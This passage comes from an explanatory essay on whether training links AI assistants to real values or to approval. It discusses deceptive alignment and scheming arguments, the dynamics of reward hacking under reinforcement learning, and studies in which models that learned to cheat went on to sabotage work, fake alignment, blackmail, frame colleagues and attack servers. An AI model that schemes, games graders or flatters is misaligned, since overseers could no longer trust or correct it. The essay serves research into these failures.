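| Computation time | The predictor has already worked out the facts, so the translator can look them up. | Human reasoning about the training questions may be quick, and the translator may have to consult a huge number of variables. |
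| Use of variables that the predictor computes late | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the video. | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether the theft takes place. |
| Working with many different predictors | The human simulator needs only the video, so it works with almost any predictor. | It could check which predictor it is attached to and answer nonsense for all others. |
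| Answers that vary too little | The predictor's internal state contains details that the video doesn't show. | It could use that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that fit the video. |

These counterexamples show that no penalty in the table guarantees honesty. Christiano and colleagues deliberately assume whatever internal organisation causes the most trouble, so the counterexamples don't show how often real networks would fail. They also think checking a reporter's answers for consistency across many inputs might make honesty the solution that needs the least computation.

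Pretraining on human text weakens the case for the first two penalties. Both assume that the human simulator has to reproduce human reasoning from scratch, but a language model has already learned to predict people. Both reporters may then need only a short link to what the model has already learned. Christiano and colleagues worry that if language models become harder to understand as they improve, it will be less and less clear whether their words express what the models represent as true or predict what a person would say.

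A commenter in *Article Review*, a discussion of research on latent knowledge, questions whether imperfect grading must rule out an honest reporter. The commenter points out that training strengthens the computations that produced the rewarded outputs, rather than comparing whole policies by their total reward. In reinforcement learning, this could protect an assistant that almost never overstates a painkiller limit. It offers less protection when developers train on fixed preference pairs. On the mistaken pair, the value concept favours the rejected response and approval favours the chosen one, so the gradient shifts weight from the value concept to approval.

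### A goal that training never rewarded

An assistant could also score well while pursuing a goal unrelated to its users or raters. Suppose it plans to collect as many gold coins as possible over the coming decades and has learned that training changes models that score badly. It would then protect this goal until training ends by giving raters what they want. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment, or scheming.

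*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) compares three ways for a network to perform perfectly in training. The network can store the training objective in its weights, store a pointer to the part of its knowledge that describes the objective, or store some other long-term goal and work out each time that serving the training objective is useful for now. Hubinger assumes that training is thorough enough to expose any goal that only roughly matches the objective.

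His first argument starts with the rough proxies a network learns early in training, such as running to the end of the level in CoinRun. Improving these proxies soon brings little extra reward, but learning about the world continues to help. Eventually the network contains more information about what training rewards than its proxies reflect, and a change that uses this information will raise its performance.

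A pointer to the training objective would do this, but many pointers are slightly wrong. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees usually follows its mother, but not if people raised it. "What the user says" and "what the head of the company says" are also different pointers, and training has to correct the wrong one through a series of mistakes. Hubinger thinks it would be easier to extend the network's existing proxies into long-term goals. The network's existing planning, drawing on all its information about the training objective, would then lead it to serve that objective.

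His other argument is about simplicity. All three networks need the same knowledge and ability to plan, so he compares only the goals they have to store. As the training objective becomes more complicated, a full copy of it and an adequate pointer to it both get longer, while "gold coins, in the long run" stays short. The deceptive network needs the most computation at run time, because it has to reason from gold coins to the painkiller answer. Hubinger doesn't expect this to help much against deception, since favouring low computation seems to produce networks that generalise badly. In one translation experiment, networks just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new text.

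One objection to the simplicity argument is that to serve the training objective, a deceptive network must also locate it within what it has learned. Another network could locate the objective the same way and simply pursue it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, similarly argues that we should count only the extra complexity of pointing at a concept the network already has. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of its capacity for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Honesty then takes up at most a millionth of the network, and using it as a goal should add much less.

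Carlsmith notes that the argument also applies to the pointers. Some long-term goal may be slightly simpler to point to than the intended one, because there are so many possible long-term goals. He considers this the best version of the simplicity argument, but he isn't sure the effect is large.

The size of this advantage depends on how we measure it. If a long-term goal took 10 fewer bits to name than the intended one, the saving would be negligible compared with the size of the network. But a learner that favours short descriptions would favour that goal by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, to 1. No training data could reverse those odds, because both solutions produce the same outputs in training. The advantage would disappear if the longer time horizon and extra planning took 10 bits to specify, and nobody knows whether they would.

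Hubinger's comparison also implies that, in the painkiller pair, a network with a perfect pointer to the training objective would still give the wrong limit, because the labels reward that answer. His argument avoids this problem by assuming that training can reliably distinguish what developers want from everything else. He also doubts that a network would aim at the reward signal itself, which could mean a mathematical function, the contents of some transistors or several other things. He suggests that the simplest pointer would probably refer to something like people. That makes approval a more likely target than the exact workings of the label process.

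### Whether the nearest goal is a deceptive one

Carlsmith considers a version of the path argument that resembles premise 4. Suppose a model already understands that it is in training, and its current goal earns good but not maximum reward. Gradient descent should then change the goal to one that earns the maximum. The goal that developers specified would earn it, but so would almost any ambitious long-term goal, if scheming is a good way to pursue that goal. Because there are so many such goals, one of them may be closer to the current goal than the specified goal is.

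He also gives reasons for doubt. Each small change to the weights has to improve the reward, and a slightly longer time horizon may not help until the model also plans around its training. Before the model understands training, it has to score well without scheming, so its goal should already be close to the specified one. Its goal may also be a tangle of habits and impulses, and redirecting these towards slightly better behaviour of the same kind seems easier than making them serve a distant purpose.

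Wheaton develops the reply about closeness. Suppose a pretrained model already aims to follow instructions within ethical limits, but it misunderstands some of the limits. It has only this flawed version of the training goal, so it can't tell that its version differs from the actual one and has nothing to be deceptive about. When the flaw lowers its reward, gradient descent can correct the concept, which raises reward immediately. To make the model deceptive, training would have to form a second, more accurate concept of the training goal while leaving the old one as the model's own goal. A small step towards that second concept doesn't raise reward by itself, much as a weight has little effect while the next weight in its path is close to zero.

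The argument depends on the order in which these abilities appear. Wheaton accepts that deception is more likely if a model pursues an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips, before it understands what training rewards. The model could then immediately improve its score by acting on even a flawed understanding of the training goal. He thinks this order is unlikely for a model pretrained on most of the internet, because instructions and basic ethics are among the first things it learns. Hubinger also expects knowledge to come early, but concludes that it will develop faster than the model's goals. They therefore disagree mostly about whether a model already has a fixed long-term goal by the time it understands its training.

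One reader pointed out that in realistic training the labels reward some lies and harmful answers, so a model that understood its training might come to aim for high ratings. Wheaton answered that he was arguing only against deceptive alignment. If the painkiller assistant aims at what is good for users, the mistaken pair lowers its reward, and "correcting" its goal means moving towards what raters approve of. It probably learned both concepts in pretraining, so it doesn't have to form a new one. Approval also agrees with the value concept on most pairs, so it is a better candidate for the nearest goal than a plan to collect gold coins. Correcting the existing goal in small steps is therefore a reason to expect less scheming and more flattery.

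### Counting the possible goals

Other arguments for scheming rely on counting. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* observes that a powerful model will pursue many things as means to its final goal. This suggests that, conversely, most models pursuing any given objective do so as a means to something else. In what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so training will probably find a schemer. He gives more weight to a weaker, "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial probability.

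Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* applies the same reasoning to a case where we know the answer. When researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers, the number of functions that fit all 992 had over 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other sum wrong, yet the network learned to solve new problems. Training can also reach bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data, and these networks were often close in weight space to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

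The addition example counts functions, but gradient descent changes weights, and some functions occupy far more of weight space than others. The volume measure allows for this. Suppose $N$ long-term goals each fit the labels as well as the intended goal, but each has a learning coefficient that is higher by $\Delta\lambda$ because scheming needs extra machinery. Over $n$ training examples, a Bayesian learner gives the schemers as a group odds of roughly

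$$N\, n^{-\Delta\lambda}$$

to 1, ignoring differences in the prior. With 10,000 goals and 50,000 examples, the odds are even at $\Delta\lambda = 0.85$. Each extra weight that needs a precise value typically adds ½, so two such weights would be enough to cancel the advantage of numbers. If the network already had all the machinery, $\Delta\lambda$ could be close to zero and the schemers would be far ahead. Counting goals therefore settles little until someone has estimated the cost of the machinery.

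*Counting arguments in AI safety* states the general form of a counting argument, with the explicit condition that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Belrose and Pope think there is such a reason, because training shapes networks to imitate the behaviour in their data. They also doubt that networks contain a separate goal that training could swap for another. They think a network learns many habits for different contexts, and that people describe some of the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal.

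They illustrate this with a hospital system in which a language model proposes operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect that if the system compared far more plans, it would find some that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers, although that might also prevent lawsuits.

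Belrose and Pope's argument works for overfitting but not for approval. A network that memorises its training data fails on new data of the same kind, whereas one that predicts approval does well on new pairs from the same raters. If training produces networks that imitate the pattern in the labels, and the labels favour the wrong painkiller limit, we should expect the network to learn the wrong limit too. So if Belrose and Pope are right, scheming is less likely, but the network is no more likely to learn the value concept rather than approval.

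### How the rivals rank

The table compares each rival against a link to the value concept. The entries apply when pretraining has produced the value concept and approval as single features of similar strength, and when some labels are wrong.

| | Approval concept | Detailed model of the label process | Long-term goal of another kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network must represent | What raters would approve of | The raters' errors, habits and instructions, and any errors of the reward model | The goal, the fact that it is in training, and what training rewards |
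| Link to be added | From approval to the output | From the predicted label to the output | From the goal to planning, and from planning to the output |
| Distance in weight space | About the same | Probably larger | Small if only a time horizon has to change, otherwise large |
| Rank or free parameters | About the same | More | Few or many, for the same reason |
| Speed at the start | Slightly faster, because it matches more labels | Slow for the parts that training has to build | Slow if the parts help only together |
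| Description length | About the same | Longer, but the fit makes up for it with enough labels | Short for the goal, unknown for the planning |
| Volume of good weights | Similar $\lambda$ and a better fit | Higher $\lambda$ and the best fit | Many goals, each probably with a higher $\lambda$ |
| KL divergence from the start | Low if the starting model already tends to please | Higher if the label process rewards unusual text | Depends only on its answers, so the same as for any other network that gives them |
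| Computation at run time | Almost nothing extra | Some extra | The most, because of the added reasoning |

Part of the dispute over deceptive alignment is about whether training favours models with short descriptions, models that take few training steps to reach, or models that run quickly. Hubinger argues that deceptive models have the advantage on the first two measures and agrees that they do worse on the third. Even if everyone agreed that description length is what matters, they would still need to know how much longer an aligned model's description is. Hubinger thinks developers could fairly easily overcome a difference of 10 bits, but 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. There are also factual disagreements about whether networks have goals that can change separately from their abilities, and whether they understand training before they acquire long-term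 goals.

The choice of measure matters less for the concept of approval. By nearly every measure, gradient descent can reuse this concept about as easily as the value concept, and it fits mistaken labels better. How far an assistant comes to rely on approval depends mainly on how often raters are mistaken, how strongly the network represents each concept and how long training runs.

### Evidence on flattery and on graders

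If training linked reward models to an accurate concept of approval, the models should agree with people about flattery. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the models and people agreed not much more often than chance. The models had therefore learned little about when these people liked flattery, although the people who labeled the training data may have had different tastes.

The language models used as judges chose flattery far more often than people did, so they seem to have relied on agreeable wording more than on an accurate prediction of approval. Flattery also doesn't seem to depend on a single direction, since removing one did little to reduce it in tests by Fein and colleagues. An assistant that flatters its users may therefore have learned a crude habit without learning to predict approval in general.

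The reward models that Clymer and colleagues trained behaved more like a human simulator when they picked answers that repeated common misconceptions, but their general preference for probable text could also explain those choices. A little further training usually corrected the models, so the original labels had probably left them relying on the wrong feature when a better one was readily available.

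The evidence that models use information about their graders is mostly behavioural. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 hacked impossible coding tasks, and Anthropic's automated researchers found ways to game their evaluation. A model needs some information about how a test works to pass it without doing the task. It can often get this by reading the test, so the behaviour doesn't show that training has linked the model's outputs to a concept of the grader. Gaming a test doesn't require a long-term goal either, so it is weak evidence of scheming.

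Developers could test for the link more directly by changing only what the assistant knows about the grader. They could ask for the painkiller limit twice, saying in one prompt that the answer will go to a grader who believes the higher figure. An assistant whose behaviour depended only on what is good for the user would give the same limit both times. If the answer changed, developers could look for the responsible direction in the activations and check whether removing it restored the correct limit. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because the assistant might already be giving the limit it expects most raters to believe. Developers would therefore also need questions that most raters get wrong but for which the network represents the right answer.

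## Whether the first cheap solution survives long reinforcement learning

An assistant that starts out relying on the value concept may later stop. In Case C of the worked model, the model relied mainly on the value concept early on, but approval later replaced it. That model learned from fixed data, but developers also put assistants through long runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own responses. Premise 4 must still hold at the end of such a run.

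### Behaviour the model never tries

Suppose a coding assistant can either solve a task honestly or exploit a flaw in the grader, and the exploit earns $\Delta$ more reward on average. Let $q$ be the probability that the assistant tries the exploit, and $z$ the log-odds. In very small steps, the basic policy gradient changes $z$ at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \Delta\, q\,(1-q)$$

The factor $q$ appears because training can reinforce only the exploits that the assistant tries. With $\Delta = 1$, an exploit rate that starts at 25% takes about 5 units of time to reach 50%. It takes 25 units from a start of 5%, 108 from 1% and over 1,000 from 0.1%. Algorithms that rescale the rewards within each group of attempts shorten the delay but don't remove it.

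Some exploits may never appear during training. An exploit with a one-in-a-million probability on each attempt has only a 27% chance of appearing even once in 320,000 attempts. Training can still make it more likely indirectly, by strengthening a feature it shares with other rewarded responses.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports how often two open models used exploits when nobody asked them to look for any. GPT-OSS did so in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%. Qwen was also slow to learn to exploit graders during reinforcement learning, and EleutherAI suspects that this is connected to its low rate of unprompted exploits.

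An early link to the value concept can therefore protect itself for a while, but the protection weakens once exploits begin to pay.

### What a KL penalty changes

Exploration mainly affects how soon the exploit spreads. A KL penalty also affects where training ends. By the formula for the optimal policy, the final odds of the exploit are its starting odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. For an exploit that starts at 1% and earns 0.5 more reward than an honest attempt, the results are:

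| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Final share of exploits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% |

Longer training doesn't change these shares, because they describe the optimum. A strong enough penalty can preserve good behaviour indefinitely, even though cheating gets more reward. Without a penalty, any positive $\Delta$ is eventually enough for cheating to take over, as long as the assistant keeps trying it.

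The penalty keeps the assistant close to a reference model, but some developers update that model during training. At $\beta = 0.2$, updating the reference model once, after the share has reached 11%, would let the share rise to 60%. The penalty applies only to outputs, so it preserves the starting behaviour whether or not the value concept produces it.

*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a research talk, describes how heavily optimizing a proxy reward can leave the true reward lower than under the reference policy. It proposes optimizing the proxy while staying close to the reference policy's behavior, and presents a theorem that gives a lower bound on the resulting improvement in true reward.

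### RL's Razor

Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting policy even without a penalty, a tendency that Shenfeld and colleagues call RL's Razor. To find its cause, they compared four training methods on science questions. Two methods used the model's own responses and two used responses from elsewhere. In each pair, one method also learned from incorrect responses. The first two reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting policy than the other two, and learning from incorrect responses made little difference.

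The tendency to make the smallest policy change that earns full reward can either preserve honest behaviour or end it, depending on what earns the reward. Suppose half of the assistant's attempts are honest solutions that pass, and another 0.1% are exploits that pass. The nearest policy that always passes, measured by KL divergence, keeps them in the same proportion, so it cheats about 0.2% of the time. Now suppose the task is impossible and only the exploits pass. The nearest policy that always passes then cheats every time, at a KL divergence of $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ from the original policy.

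RL's Razor therefore supports premise 4 as a claim about behaviour, but it helps the value concept only where good behaviour earns the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that nobody knows whether the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting holds for the largest models.

### Path-dependent training

Training is path-dependent if an early solution affects which solution the network ends up with. Otherwise, different early solutions lead to the same result, given the same data and reward. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* analyses the two possibilities separately because the evidence on how networks learn doesn't settle which is closer to the truth.

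Both outcomes occur in the worked model. In Case A, training from zero gives length 90% of the credit, but if the value concept already supplies the whole output when training starts, there is no error left and length gets none. In Case C, the same head start only delays the point at which approval overtakes the value concept, from $t = 17.7$ to $t = 20.1$, and approval eventually gets all the credit either way. An early solution can survive indefinitely if it always matches the reward, but mistaken labels keep shifting credit away from it.

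*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* gives possible mechanisms for strong path dependence. A network might settle into one of several stable sets of concepts, or an early feature might work well enough that no other feature forms to do the same job. In reinforcement learning, exploration is another mechanism, because the early solution influences the later training data, whereas pretraining text doesn't change in response to the model.

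The case for weak path dependence rests on the Bayesian picture, in which the prior and the data determine the final solution. Grokking, in which a general solution replaces an early one, gives it some support. Long training and varied data also create more chances for an early shortcut to fail.

If path dependence is strong, good early training could have lasting effects, but small differences between runs might also produce different values. If it is weak, runs should produce more consistent results, but developers have to correct the reward or the learning method because the effects of good early training won't last.

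Experiments on model spec midtraining, in which a model is trained on documents about its intended behaviour before it learns from examples, suggest that the effects of early training can last. Anthropic varied the number of later examples from 1,250 to 80,000, and models that had first been trained on the documents did better at every amount. But the examples taught good behaviour too, so this was closer to Case A than to Case C.

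### Broader misalignment after reward hacking

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told models about possible exploits, through synthetic documents or prompts, and then trained them by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic used for its own models. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work, cooperating with malicious people and pretending to accept their training goals. Training on the documents alone had not made the models misaligned.

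The result suggests that rewarding one kind of bad behaviour can strengthen a broader bad concept, as training on insecure code can. MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and using inoculation prompting.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and got less consistent results. When prompts described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most of the three KL settings tested, including no penalty. Overall misalignment was only about 4–6% in the worst of these runs. When the models learned about the exploits from documents instead, two of the four learned to cheat, with overall misalignment of 6–13%. Most of this misalignment came from one test, in which a model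 could frame a colleague. Two runs of the same small model framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time, so chance in training may have had a considerable effect.

The documents also increased misalignment in two models before any reinforcement learning, so reward hacking can't explain all of the change. Models trained with the strongest KL penalty also more often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

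Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents and the KL penalty. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b in a varied set of coding environments, where both models discovered exploits during training. The models came to cheat often, and sometimes cheated in unfamiliar environments, but showed almost no misalignment on the six tests from Anthropic's study. This remained true when the researchers told the models in strong terms never to cheat but kept rewarding cheating.

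Supervised training could make both models broadly misaligned, so they weren't immune. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a collection of strategies for particular situations, along with a slight preference for using them. If so, a reward can override good behaviour in coding without displacing whatever governs behaviour elsewhere. The documents in the other studies may have presented reward hacking as a single trait and associated it with a malicious character, although Yudelson and Ivanov also say their own training may have been too weak.

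In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to weaken that association in advance by training a model on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, yet still became strongly misaligned after it learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting in the same setting prevented the misalignment. They found that training on documents could add new associations with predictable effects but did not reliably override existing ones. A pretrained concept may therefore still influence the outcome of reinforcement learning even when the model's stated opinions suggest otherwise.

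### Early character under later training

Several studies in 2026 gave models good character traits, then tested whether later training removed them. The results depended largely on what the later training rewarded.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. In a separate test of persistence, models trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage during reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, where the reward favoured the same behaviour as the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

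OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a more neutral reward. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, and another copy on the same number about badly behaved ones. A third copy saw neither set. All three were then trained on maths, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training. The copies still ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but the first two showed no consistent difference in realistic conversations. All three had about the same average scores on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

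This is evidence that early training can have little effect on later behaviour, but it doesn't show that reward displaced good values, since scores on most of the conversational tests rose during reinforcement learning. The documents may never have created a strong link between values and realistic actions.

Reinforcement learning itself can also make a model resistant to later training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction, then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Its behaviour outside medicine declined far less than that of a model with no reinforcement learning. But ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided some of the same protection. The harmful stage also used supervised training, so the experiment didn't test whether the traits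 survive a conflicting reward.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested such a conflict. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution with five rules. Three were to be honest, avoid harm and never game an evaluation. The other two were arbitrary preferences, for American options and for certain cheeses, which made it easy to measure how much of the training remained. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

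In one experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, up from 8%. The models with character training had reached 60% by then and had roughly caught up by 120 steps. When other prompts in the same run continued to reward following the constitution, the rate after 120 steps was still 65%. A model whose character training had left out the rule against harm resisted about as well, so the delay didn't depend on that rule.

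In the models with character training, 92% of harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules didn't apply to the request, compared with 34% in the original model. Reinforcement learning had apparently weakened the rules' effect on the models' answers without removing the models' ability to recall them.

In the other experiment, the reward favoured cheating on coding tasks. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new tasks. The models with character training also learned to cheat, but on short writing tasks with exploitable grading they still cheated about half as often as the original model. Their preference for certain cheeses mostly survived both experiments. Their preference for American options often faded, even in runs where the reward didn't oppose it.

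These experiments used one 20-billion-parameter model and deliberately extreme rewards. Still, Khursheed and colleagues think that rewarding rule-breaking during training could be one factor behind recent incidents, including an attack by OpenAI agents on the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

In tests on Gemma and GLM models, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that a small amount of conflicting data could override a motivation the models had learned from documents. However, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which language models tended to revert to patterns from pretraining after further training. That tendency could help preserve a value concept from pretraining, but it would equally help preserve any bad concept learned at the same stage.

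### Observations that would show displacement

Bad behaviour late in training doesn't by itself show that another concept has taken over from an early value concept, because the assistant may never have relied on the value concept or may have forgotten it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find the value concept in an early checkpoint and show that removing it changes the assistant's choices. If another concept has since taken over, removing the value concept at later checkpoints should change fewer choices, while removing a concept of approval or of the grader should change more. A probe should also still be able to detect the value concept, since otherwise the network may have lost it.

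Researchers would also need prompts on which the two concepts lead to different answers, and a second run of the same length in which good behaviour always earns the reward. If the value concept lost influence in both runs, long training would be a more likely cause than the gap between values and reward. To test path dependence, researchers could take two checkpoints that rely on different concepts and give both the same further training.

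None of the studies described here made all of these observations. Khursheed and colleagues recorded the change in behaviour most clearly, but they say they could not identify the mechanism inside the network from their tests. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* states that it did not test whether its improvements in alignment survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

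The clearest loss of early behaviour occurred in much smaller networks. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) first taught them rules of conduct, then rewarded them only for completing tasks. In some networks, the probability of breaking a rule rose from under 1% to over 99% within five encounters with each situation. In networks that kept training on all their earlier experience, the probability was about 12% in one set-up and at most 0.01% in another. Developers could likewise mix earlier examples into long reinforcement learning runs, but examples from one setting may not protect behaviour in another, as Khursheed and colleagues found when they tried to keep rewarding adherence to the constitution.
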